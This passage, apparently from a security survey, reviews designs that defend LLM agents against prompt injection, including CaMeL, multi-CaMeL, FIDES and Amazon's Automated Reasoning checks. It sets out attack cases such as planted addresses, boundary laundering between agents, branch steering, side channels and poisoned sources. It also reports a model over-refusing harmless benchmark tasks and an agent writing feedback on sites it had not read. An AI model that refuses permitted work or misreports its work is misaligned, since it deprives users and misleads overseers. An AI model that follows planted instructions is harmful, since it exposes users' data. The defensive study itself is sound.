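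*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a further gap. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that the meeting notes give Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged LLM plans the right steps, but the quarantined LLM has to extract the address from the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can substitute another address, and the assistant will send the document there. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and welcomed the paper's replacement, CaMeL, as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

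### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", follows the code-then-execute pattern, one of those in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged LLM turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It does this before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It calls the tools, and it calls the quarantined LLM as a function that must return a particular type of value, such as a date or an email address.
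3. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. "Sources" records where the value came from and "readers" records who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that inspects the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the analyst asks the log assistant to send last night's login report to the engineer on call, whose address is in the team's handover notes. The privileged LLM might write:

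```
notes = read_file("handover notes")
address = ask_quarantined_llm("Find the on-call engineer's address", notes, EmailAddress)
report = get_report("logins", "last night")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An intruder has added two sentences to the notes. One gives an outside address as the engineer's new address, and the other is an instruction to delete the report.

| Line | What the interpreter does | Labels on the result |
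|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the notes, including the planted sentences | Source: a shared file, so untrusted |
| 2 | Sends the notes to the quarantined LLM, which returns the outside address | Source: the same untrusted file |
| 3 | Fetches the report | Source: the cloud provider; readers: the security team |
| 4 | Runs the policy for sending email, which denies the call | None, because no email goes out |

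The instruction to delete the report has no effect. The privileged LLM finished writing the program before line 1 ran, so it never saw the notes, and the program contains no call that deletes anything. On line 2, the quarantined LLM can return only an email address.

Line 4 depends on the policy, and choosing one is harder than it looks. One reasonable policy requires the recipient to be on the report's list of readers. Another requires the address to come from a trusted source, such as the analyst or the company directory.

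| Address in the notes | If the recipient must be a permitted reader | If the address must come from a trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's real address | Allowed | Denied, or sent to the analyst for approval |
| An outsider's address | Denied | Denied, or sent to the analyst for approval |
| Another team member's address | Allowed | Denied, or sent to the analyst for approval |

The first policy lets an intruder misdirect the report within the team, perhaps to an account the intruder already controls. The second policy prevents this but also blocks the legitimate request. CaMeL tracks where a value came from but cannot verify whether it is true, so genuine and planted addresses from the same file get the same label.

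### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. This means the system can run only the sequences of tool calls that the program allows, and the program depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. If the labels and policies are correct, the policies also guarantee that data cannot reach a recipient they forbid.

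Untrusted data can still influence which actions happen. If the program includes the line "if the summary reports an intrusion, lock the account", planted text can determine whether the account is locked. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. An attacker can choose between the program's branches but cannot add one.

Like ClawGuard, CaMeL does not stop a planted log entry from changing the verdict to "no sign of intrusion". The interpreter would correctly label the verdict as coming from untrusted data, but every verdict would have it, so the label wouldn't help the analyst decide which ones to doubt.

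CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. In the medical chatbot, where the patient may be the attacker, the privileged LLM would write whatever program the patient asked for, and only the policies would restrict it. A builder could guard against this by adding template replacement. With ten approved templates, an expert could write and inspect ten programs in advance, so no LLM would have to plan while the system was running.

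The guarantee also depends on the interpreter working correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw that Garby and colleagues (2026) found in how CaMeL tracks values that depend on a condition. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if a log summary mentions an intrusion. If planted text keeps the intrusion out of the summary, "urgent" stays "no" and may keep a trusted label, even though the attacker determined its value.

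### Two secure agents can form an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a system of several agents can be unsafe even if each one runs CaMeL. They set up a main agent, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends messages, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

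The database agent and the main agent followed their programs correctly, because their privileged LLMs never received the planted text. The main agent then wrote "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary, and passed the message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request. Its privileged LLM read the planted instruction in the summary and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

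Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can arise in almost any hierarchy of agents with a source of untrusted data. If an agent with access to that source can pass a result to an agent below it, the lower agent's program depends on untrusted data. If the agent with access has no agent below it, its parent can call it once to get the data and again with an instruction that contains the data. The proof assumes that some user request would lead to these calls, which is a mild assumption for general-purpose agents.

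Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two channels. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. Data travels separately, with its labels, in variables that the receiving agent's privileged LLM never sees. The same rule would suit a two-part system in which the front end and back end are both agents, since the back end would otherwise treat the front end's message as a trusted request.

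### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It plants hostile instructions in the data and uses fixed code to check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations of user task and attack.

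Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attack cases with five models. They set no policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from data.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | Harmless tasks solved without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
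| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded against any model. Every attack that got past CaMeL on the individual agents was a case of boundary laundering.

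Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss of performance from multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 solved fewer than a third as many tasks with multi-CaMeL as it did without any protection. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because AgentDojo resembles a security test, and these refusals lowered its scores. On the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals, it solved 91 per cent without CaMeL and 84 per cent with either version of CaMeL.

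In the GPT-5.5 row, CaMeL lowered task completion by 13 percentage points, or 21 with multi-CaMeL, and stopped no attacks that the model hadn't already resisted. Its benefit for this model is protection against attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming competition in which attackers adapted to the models and every frontier model sometimes failed. A company has to decide whether protection against such attackers is worth losing roughly one task in seven.

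Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies switched on, using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it ran a program that didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner might fix these failures. In another 17 tasks, both systems blocked the program for breaking a policy. These were false refusals because there were no attacks, and a better planner would avoid them only if it could find a program that complied with the policy.

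### Labels without a fixed program

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that uses similar labels but lets the planner choose one step at a time. Each value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Anything derived from two confidential values is open only to people who may read both, so

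{Ana, Ben, Chi} ∩ {Ben, Chi, Dev} = {Ben, Chi}

FIDES enforces two main policies. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. A message may go out only if every recipient is permitted to read the data in it. This confidentiality policy alone wouldn't stop an injection from triggering a message, but it would limit who could receive the data.

FIDES passes trusted results directly to the planner and hides untrusted ones in variables. If the planner needs the contents of a variable, it can open it, but the planner's whole context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions after that. Alternatively, the planner can have a quarantined LLM answer a narrow question about the variable, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy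 may let the planner act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed, averaged over five runs. The basic planner reads everything. With policy checks, it can't take most consequential actions once it has read untrusted data.

| Task area | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner with policies | FIDES with policies |
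|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The headline result is that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both are checked against policies. The unprotected planner completed an average of about 84 per cent of tasks across the four areas, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES. FIDES did better with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and its lead over the policy-checked basic planner rose to 16 points.

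The unprotected planner allowed 152 successful attacks, and FIDES with policies allowed none. Two of the researchers' choices affect the second figure. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, whereas a company has to label its data without a list of future attacks. They also inspected the apparent successes by hand and excluded attacks that changed text but not the planner's actions. That definition of success is sensible for a bank agent, but it leaves out attacks that produce a false forensic verdict.

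Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of confidential data. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, in what order or how quickly, may still infer something about the data. A stricter property, noninterference, would prevent confidential data from affecting anything an outsider can see. They consider it impractical because the agent could hardly do anything visible after reading a secret.

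Two designs from 2026 try to recover some of the lost usefulness or to check more than single calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and tells the planner which policies apply so that it can avoid breaking them. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of each of the ten actions. The user must then spot any injection, which may be reasonable for one email but not for 3,000 log records.

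CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible states, and a model checker searches every path through the map for violations. A security team could require that a human approve before the system isolates a computer from the network, or that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or escalated. CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so they can't easily express such rules.

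In one test, the user wrote that time was short and told the system to skip the approval and isolate the machine. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting program, so whole-program rules can also restrain a careless or hostile user. The researchers also wrote seven unsafe programs by hand, designed to go beyond CaMeL's policies. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This result shows what CaMeLoT can check, but not how often real programs break such rules.

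### Objections to CaMeL in practice

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) list obstacles to using CaMeL in a company and propose a remedy for each. The first obstacle is that CaMeL trusts the user's request, even though an attacker can trick an honest employee into pasting hostile text. They suggest screening each request for suspicious links, override phrases and unusual wording. Such a filter may help, but it has the weaknesses of any classifier or keyword rule, and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover attacks the filter misses.

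They also object that CaMeL doesn't inspect the answer the user reads. A summary of a PDF could repeat a planted instruction to forward the file to an outside address. They propose a second model that audits each answer, and cite accuracy above 90 per cent on MNLI. But MNLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from or contradicts another, so the figure is little evidence that the auditor would detect attacks. A simpler proposal, which fits CaMeL's existing design, is to label values from uploaded files and bar their use in irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception.

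To reduce refusals, Tallam and Miller would sort actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Listing calendar events | Basic check of the data's source |
| Yellow | Moving a file to a shared folder | Confirmation by the user if any argument is untrusted |
| Red | Sending email or money | Full capability checks and multi-factor approval |

They give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67 per cent, but their reference for that figure leads to a different paper. They expect the tiers to raise the rate but report no test. The green tier would need care because fetching a web page looks like a read-only action, yet an attacker can hide stolen data in the page's address, as Willison's 2023 article describes.

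A more technical objection is that side channels can still leak information. If a program fetches a harmless web page once for every failed login, the page's owner can count the requests and learn the number of failures. Errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value also leak information, as does the time a step takes. Tallam and Miller recommend capping or batching such loops, returning errors as ordinary values, and padding sensitive operations so that they always take the same time. They would also rewrite the interpreter in a smaller language and prove noninterference, with exceptions for approved channels. Those exceptions would have to be generous to avoid the problem that Costa and colleagues describe.

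They estimate that using two LLMs effectively doubles the number of model calls. At one to two seconds per call to GPT-4, reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. They propose three ways to reduce this overhead: reusing approved programs for common requests, replacing the quarantined LLM with ordinary code for structured data, and putting many documents into one prompt. They report that the first two together cut tokens and delay by up to 50 per cent in internal tests, but give no details of the tests.

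Reusing programs and parsing with ordinary code both suit a log assistant. They may also improve its security, because experts can review a stored program and a parser can't follow instructions. Putting many records into one prompt is riskier, because it gives up the isolation that map-reduce provides. The remaining objection is that every tool needs a policy and someone has to keep that policy current.

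### Known steps and open investigations

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by how much information the planner needs while the task runs. "Send my top three emails to a colleague" requires the same tool calls whatever the emails contain. So does "summarise my top three emails and send the summary", as long as a quarantined LLM writes the summary. But the right actions for "If one of them requests a meeting, add it to my calendar" depend on what the emails say. By their count, such data-dependent tasks make up 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks, but about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks.

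CaMeL can handle a simple dependency by including both branches in the program, but it has trouble when the planner can't predict the branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the failures on harmless tasks came from committing to a program too early. Sometimes a result showed that another step was necessary, but the program didn't include it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period, so it returned data for a similar one, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. In a forensic system, the same error could produce a confident report about the wrong night.

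A completed task can also hide this problem. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the system to read two people's websites and send each of them feedback. Peters-Gill and colleagues present a multi-CaMeL run as a successful defence that also completed this task. In that run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback into the program, including praise for one site's "clean design", before any agent had opened either site.

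Routine forensic work fits a fixed program well. Counting failed logins by account, comparing last night's settings with the approved ones and running CIAF's ransomware test all have steps that an expert can write down beforehand. A fixed program also suits a medical system that takes a completed form, looks up the relevant guideline and explains it, provided the form contains no free text.

In an open investigation, each query depends on the last result. For example, an analyst might find a login from an unfamiliar country, check which key it used, discover that the key created a second account, and then have to find out what that account did. A planner has to read these results to choose the next query, but they often include text that the intruder could influence, so reading them exposes the planner to injection.

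A builder could compromise by borrowing FIDES's narrow questions. After each query, a quarantined LLM would choose the next step from a fixed list of eight, such as "trace this key", "list new accounts" or "stop". Each choice carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so ten steps carry at most 30, which is too few to hold an instruction in practice. Account names and keys would pass between the steps as variables that the planner never sees. The intruder could still steer the investigation towards a harmless account or make it stop early, so some queries should run whatever the quarantined LLM chooses.

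The analyst could also do the planning. The system would run one short program, show her the results and wait for her next question. She can recognise a lead that was not listed in advance, and she is unlikely to obey an instruction in a browser name. However, the system trusts her questions, including any text she pastes into them, so the interface should let her select a record by number, which would keep its text in a variable.

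## What must the domain back end check for itself?

A user with no malicious intent can get a wrong answer even if the front end works perfectly and the planner never reads untrusted text. Someone may have altered the log, medical document or ontology that the back end consults, or the LLM may make a mistake, as it did in CIAF's ransomware test.

How much of an answer software can verify depends on how the back end produces it.

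| Type of back end | What ordinary code or a solver can verify | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology lookup | The entry exists and matches the approved version | Whether the expert's entry is right |
| Retrieval from documents | The passage appears word for word in the document | Whether these are the passages that matter |
| Rules engine or solver | The conclusion follows from the rules and the facts supplied | Whether the rules and facts are true and complete |
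| LLM judgement | The output has the right format and cites records that exist | Whether the judgement is right |

Many systems combine several of these. CIAF, for example, looks up a prompt in an ontology and then relies on an LLM's judgement. Software could confirm that the prompt is the approved one, but not that the judgement is correct.

### Showing only the source's own words

One case study in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the leaflets contain no injections, because the pharmaceutical industry is heavily regulated. The attacker is the user, who tries to get an answer that the law forbids. Depending on the country, the law may forbid the chatbot to comment on competitors' products, or to answer "no" when a user asks whether a medicine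 causes nausea and the leaflet mentions a slight chance of it. If someone taking sertraline (an antidepressant) asks whether paracetamol is safe for a headache, even "ask a doctor" could count as medical advice that is not in the leaflet.

In the safer design, the LLM only finds the relevant passages in the leaflet and the system displays them. Code can enforce this strictly if the LLM returns passage numbers and the code prints those passages from the stored leaflet. Then no user question can produce a sentence that isn't in the leaflet. Asking the LLM to cite the leaflet doesn't prevent illegal answers, because a user can still get it to give one with a citation attached.

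A hostile user can still distort the selection, for example by instructing the LLM to leave out the contraindications (the circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug). The answer could then be dangerous even though every sentence in it is genuine. Users who do this on purpose mainly mislead themselves, but an honest patient could paste in text from a website that contains the same instruction. A simple remedy is to have the code always display the contraindications, though this makes every answer longer.

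Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest a more user-friendly version, in which the LLM summarises the selected passages without seeing the question, so the user's wording can't influence the summary directly. But the summary is new text, so code can no longer compare it with the leaflet, and the LLM might turn "a slight chance of nausea" into "nausea is unlikely to be a problem".

Omissions are harder to detect than inventions in other applications too. In another of their case studies, an assistant recommends products based on customer reviews. Citations can show that a recommended toaster has good reviews, but not why a rival toaster is missing from the list. In the log assistant, a quotation also proves only that a sentence is in the log, not that it is true.

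### Testing an answer against rules in logic

Written rules determine some answers, such as who qualifies for a refund or parental leave. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service translates such rules into formal logic and tests an LLM's answers against them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the process. An LLM first extracts rules and variables from a source document, such as a staff handbook, and the customer reviews them. When a chatbot later answers a question, several LLMs separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer asserts). An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, then checks the claims against the rules.

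Suppose the only rule is that a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. The main results are:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| Invalid | They imply the opposite | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | They allow the claim but don't imply it | Full-time, 6 months: "You are eligible" |
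| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the LLMs agree on a translation | "2 years", if the variable's description doesn't mention converting years to months |

To prove a claim valid, the solver searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows. This search can find exceptions that an LLM overlooks. An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. A chatbot tells her that she doesn't have enough, but she does if she buys credits, which cost 60 cents and are each worth a dollar. Without credits, she would pay $35.75 after a 40 per cent discount, a $10 processing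 fee and 10 per cent tax. Using credits reduces her discount to 25 per cent and raises the pre-tax price to $38.125, but 15 credits cost her only $9, leaving $23.125 to pay in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

Amazon's descriptions of Automated Reasoning checks differ in how strong a guarantee they give. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules", and the technical reference, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, defines a valid claim as "definitively true". According to the concepts page, however, the solver's step is mathematically sound, but the result is reliable only if the translation, which may contain errors,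 is correct.

An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. They ran each answer through it three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and used rules that no human had corrected. The test set is not public.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
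| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier system that also uses logic | 1 | 75 | 1.3% |

An and colleagues report a headline "soundness" above 99 per cent, defined as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals (here 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent). A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report it alongside recall, which was only 14.9 per cent. A customer who relies on an approval needs to know the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 5.6 per cent. That share depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 95 per cent of its answers were right, only about 0.6 per cent of approvals would be wrong at the same error rates.

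By this measure the service was only slightly better than three LLM judges, which approved more than twice as many correct answers. Human review of the rules seems to help considerably. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised recall from 25 to 45.5 per cent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test had only 18 answers that should have been rejected, and the researchers had run some of the tests while correcting the rules.

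The checks can also send feedback to the chatbot, which then revises its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. Because the same checks approved the revised answers, this result shows that feedback helps answers pass but does not measure how many of the extra approvals were correct.

### What an approval leaves out

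According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks do not protect against prompt injection and cover only what the policy's variables can express. In the guide's example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the checks might approve the claim.

Premises are a weak point for the same reason. The translation can take them from the chatbot's answer as well as the user's question, and the solver cannot check whether they are true. Suppose an intruder plants a false log entry showing that the security team had approved a deletion, and the log assistant reports, "The deletion was authorised because the security team had approved it." The translation could turn the approval into a premise. Given a rule that approved deletions are authorised, the solver would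 then find the claim that the deletion was authorised valid. It would be safer to take such facts from a trusted database and let the LLM supply only the claim.

A developer can also lose the protection by accident. The service reports its findings but never blocks an answer, so the application has to act on them. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that some types of request skip the checks without an error if the developer hasn't tagged the text for checking. The only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero. The page's sample code for combining several findings into one result also returns "valid" when one part of an answer is valid and the LLMs couldn't translate another part. To fail closed, an application should release an answer only if the counter is above zero, every finding is valid and no part of the text remains untranslated.

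### Wrong translations and missing rules

Suppose an LLM translates "more than 12 months" as "at least 12 months". The formula gives the wrong result only for an employee with exactly 12 months' service. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 950 translations, of which 260 lead the solver to the expected verdict but don't match a reference translation. Checking only the verdict cannot distinguish these from correct translations.

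Singh and colleagues, some of whom also work for AWS, compared ways of detecting such errors. Checking whether five translations agree, an idea similar to Amazon's confidence score, had an AUROC of 0.863, where guessing scores 0.5. This method can miss errors because LLMs can agree on the same mistake. A model the researchers trained for the task reached 0.961, which is good enough to decide which translations a person should review first but doesn't prove that a translation is correct.

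Round-trip checking did much worse in a separate comparison, scoring 0.578. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes one version, in which an LLM translates a sentence into logic, translates the formula back into ordinary language and then formalises that text. The translation passes if the two formulas are equivalent. In the parental leave example, however, once the first step has produced "at least 12 months", the other two steps can be accurate and still return the same wrong formula. The paper therefore discusses an additional check on the language itself.

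Another approach uses fixed linguistic rules to derive a sentence's possible meanings. The checker in *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation if it is logically equivalent to one of these meanings, and abstains if the analysis is inconclusive. The certificate assumes that every meaning the rules derive is a legitimate reading of the sentence. Even if that is true, the certified reading of an ambiguous sentence may not be the one its author intended. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that only the user knows the intended meaning, so no program can finally settle whether a translation matches it.

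*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes a different kind of error, in which some models leave part of a statement out of the formalisation. Exceptions are especially easy to lose if they appear far from the main rule. The airline's policy first denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and listed the exceptions later. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, which contradicted the rule that passengers denied boarding get a refund. The solver reported the contradiction as "impossible", and a human could correct it.

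Gaps that cause no contradiction are harder to notice. The parental leave rule defines who is eligible but not who is ineligible. For a full-time employee with 6 months' service, both "You are eligible" and "You are not eligible" are therefore satisfiable. An expert has to add a rule that nobody else qualifies before the solver can reject the wrong answer.

### Generating, checking and abstaining

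Many tasks have no complete set of rules. After a break-in, a security team has to decide what to do next from partial evidence, and the right action depends on the network. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, describe a system that proposes actions for this situation and withholds them if its own predictions disagree:

1. The LLM reads the logs and a description of the network, then proposes N possible actions.
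2. For each action i, it predicts Tᵢ, the time remaining until recovery if the team takes that action.
3. The software calculates how closely the predictions agree, with T̄ as their average and β as a constant that sets how strict the test is:

   λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

4. If λ is above a threshold, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains, gets feedback from an expert or a simulated copy of the network, adds the feedback to the prompt and starts again.

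In the experiments, N was 3, and β and the threshold were both 0.9. Suppose the LLM proposes isolating a database server, blocking an address and updating the firewall, and predicts that 10, 12 and 11 further actions, respectively, would then be necessary. Then λ = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, so the system abstains. Even predictions of 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, the system therefore accepts an action only when all three are identical.

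This test measures whether the predicted recovery times agree, not whether the actions are compatible or correct. "Disconnect the server" and "keep the server online" would pass if the LLM predicted the same time for both. The logs also enter the prompt as text, so a sentence planted in them could push all three predictions towards the same wrong value.

The theoretical guarantee uses a calibration set of cases in which the system would have chosen a "hallucinated" action, which Hammar and colleagues define as one that doesn't reduce the expected time to recovery. With 100 such cases and a target of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 96th-lowest value of λ, so at most four of them score above it. Another such case from the same distribution has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

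The guarantee limits the share of bad proposals that pass, but the share of accepted actions that are bad can be higher. Suppose 20 per cent of proposals are bad and 5 per cent of those pass, which is 1 per cent of all proposals. If half the good proposals pass, about 2 per cent of accepted actions are bad. If only one good proposal in 20 passes, 20 per cent of accepted actions are bad. The guarantee also covers only one check at a time, while the system keeps trying until a proposal passes. If the LLM produced only bad proposals and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that one passed within ten rounds. Feedback should make this less likely, but the proof that it eventually leads to the best action assumes that the LLM learns from it as an ideal statistician would. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration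 set, and an attacker can break that assumption by designing a new kind of incident.

Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets, using a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. Recovery took an average of 12.02 actions, compared with 16.21 for the best of three much larger models from 2025. Without abstention, the rate of hallucinated actions rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Without the predictions and feedback, the average rose to 21 actions, so the small model's advantage came from these steps. The system made an average of 2.24 feedback requests, about half of them unnecessary.

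### When the source is poisoned

None of these three mechanisms can detect convincing false information in its source. The leaflet chatbot would display a forged sentence verbatim, and a solver would correctly prove the consequences of a forged rule. In the planning system, three predictions based on the same false log entry could all agree.

A poisoned rule or ontology can do more damage than a poisoned record, because it affects every later answer. In CIAF, someone who could edit the ontology might change the ransomware rule to require "extremely high" memory use instead of "high". The system would then miss many attacks, even though the logs and questions contained no suspicious text.

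Software can protect a source against later changes but can't establish that it was right to begin with. AWS lets customers save numbered, unalterable versions of a policy, and each valid finding identifies the rules and version that support it. AWS also produces a "fidelity report" that links each rule to statements in the source document and scores how accurately the policy represents them. If an attacker has altered the source document to include a false rule, a policy that copies the rule accurately should still score well.

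Checking a second source can help if an attacker is unlikely to control both. The log assistant could compare a server's own login records with the cloud provider's and report any differences. Adding more entries from the same source is less useful. For the product recommender, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to the reviews and want no single review to have too much weight. A seller could get around this by posting a hundred fake reviews.

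### Does a narrow domain make the system safer?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current LLMs, but that designers can secure agents built for one application. One reason is that a designer can list what a narrow system may output. The log assistant, for example, may return only three verdicts, so its output cannot include a leaked password.

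The LLM can still choose the wrong verdict from the list of three, so the designer can also attach conditions to each one. Code could block "no sign of intrusion" if any record was unreadable, someone had switched off logging, or the records had a gap. An attacker would then have to satisfy those conditions as well as mislead the LLM. Writing such conditions is practical for three verdicts but not for free text.

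These limits make agents much less useful for open-ended tasks. For a coding agent, the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider uses a separate LLM to reduce outside documentation to a strict list of functions, perhaps with names of no more than 30 characters. This leaves little room for an injection, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Incident response has the same difficulty. Security teams already use playbooks, which list approved actions for each type of incident, but Hammar and colleagues criticise them as hard to keep current and often too vague to carry out.

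A system could let its planner propose any action to a human operator but let its software carry out only a few listed ones, such as blocking an address for an hour. A person would then have to understand any unusual suggestion and act on it. The operator could still approve a bad plan, especially if most of the earlier ones were good.

### Answers that serve as evidence

If a court or a doctor may rely on an answer, others must be able to check how the system reached it, perhaps years later. First, the investigation must not destroy the evidence. Hammar and colleagues count an incident as resolved only if the response has preserved the forensic evidence. In their ransomware example, responders make a bit-for-bit copy of the infected disk before wiping it. The agreement test does not enforce that order, but code could block the wipe until the system holds a copy and its hash. Hammar and colleagues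 note that designers can add such constraints to the test.

The system should also store enough to let a reviewer examine each step:

| What to store | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The original records, their hashes and the name of whoever collected them | Confirm that nobody has changed the records since collection |
| The version of the leaflet, rules or ontology | Apply the text that was in force at the time |
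| The full prompt, the exact model version and the raw output | See what the LLM received and produced, since running it again may give a different answer |
| The logical translation and the supporting rules | Repeat the proof with another solver |
| Anything the system left out or couldn't translate | Judge whether the gap matters |

A solver has its clearest advantage over an LLM judge in the fourth row. An and colleagues designed their findings to contain enough detail for someone else to verify them with a separate theorem prover. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested an LLM judge on 206 programs and specifications. The judge gave a verdict every time, but produced only what the paper calls "an opinion, with no checkable artifact". An LLM can add an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict.

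A forensic report should separate the records, the calculations that anyone can repeat and the LLM's interpretation. A lawyer can check "Account 17 logged in at 02:14 and deleted 300 files" against the provider's records, but "The pattern suggests a stolen password" is a judgement that a human expert should be ready to defend or reject. In care, the system should similarly show the doctor the patient's own words beside the completed form, and keep both the leaflet passages that the patient saw and the ones it left out.

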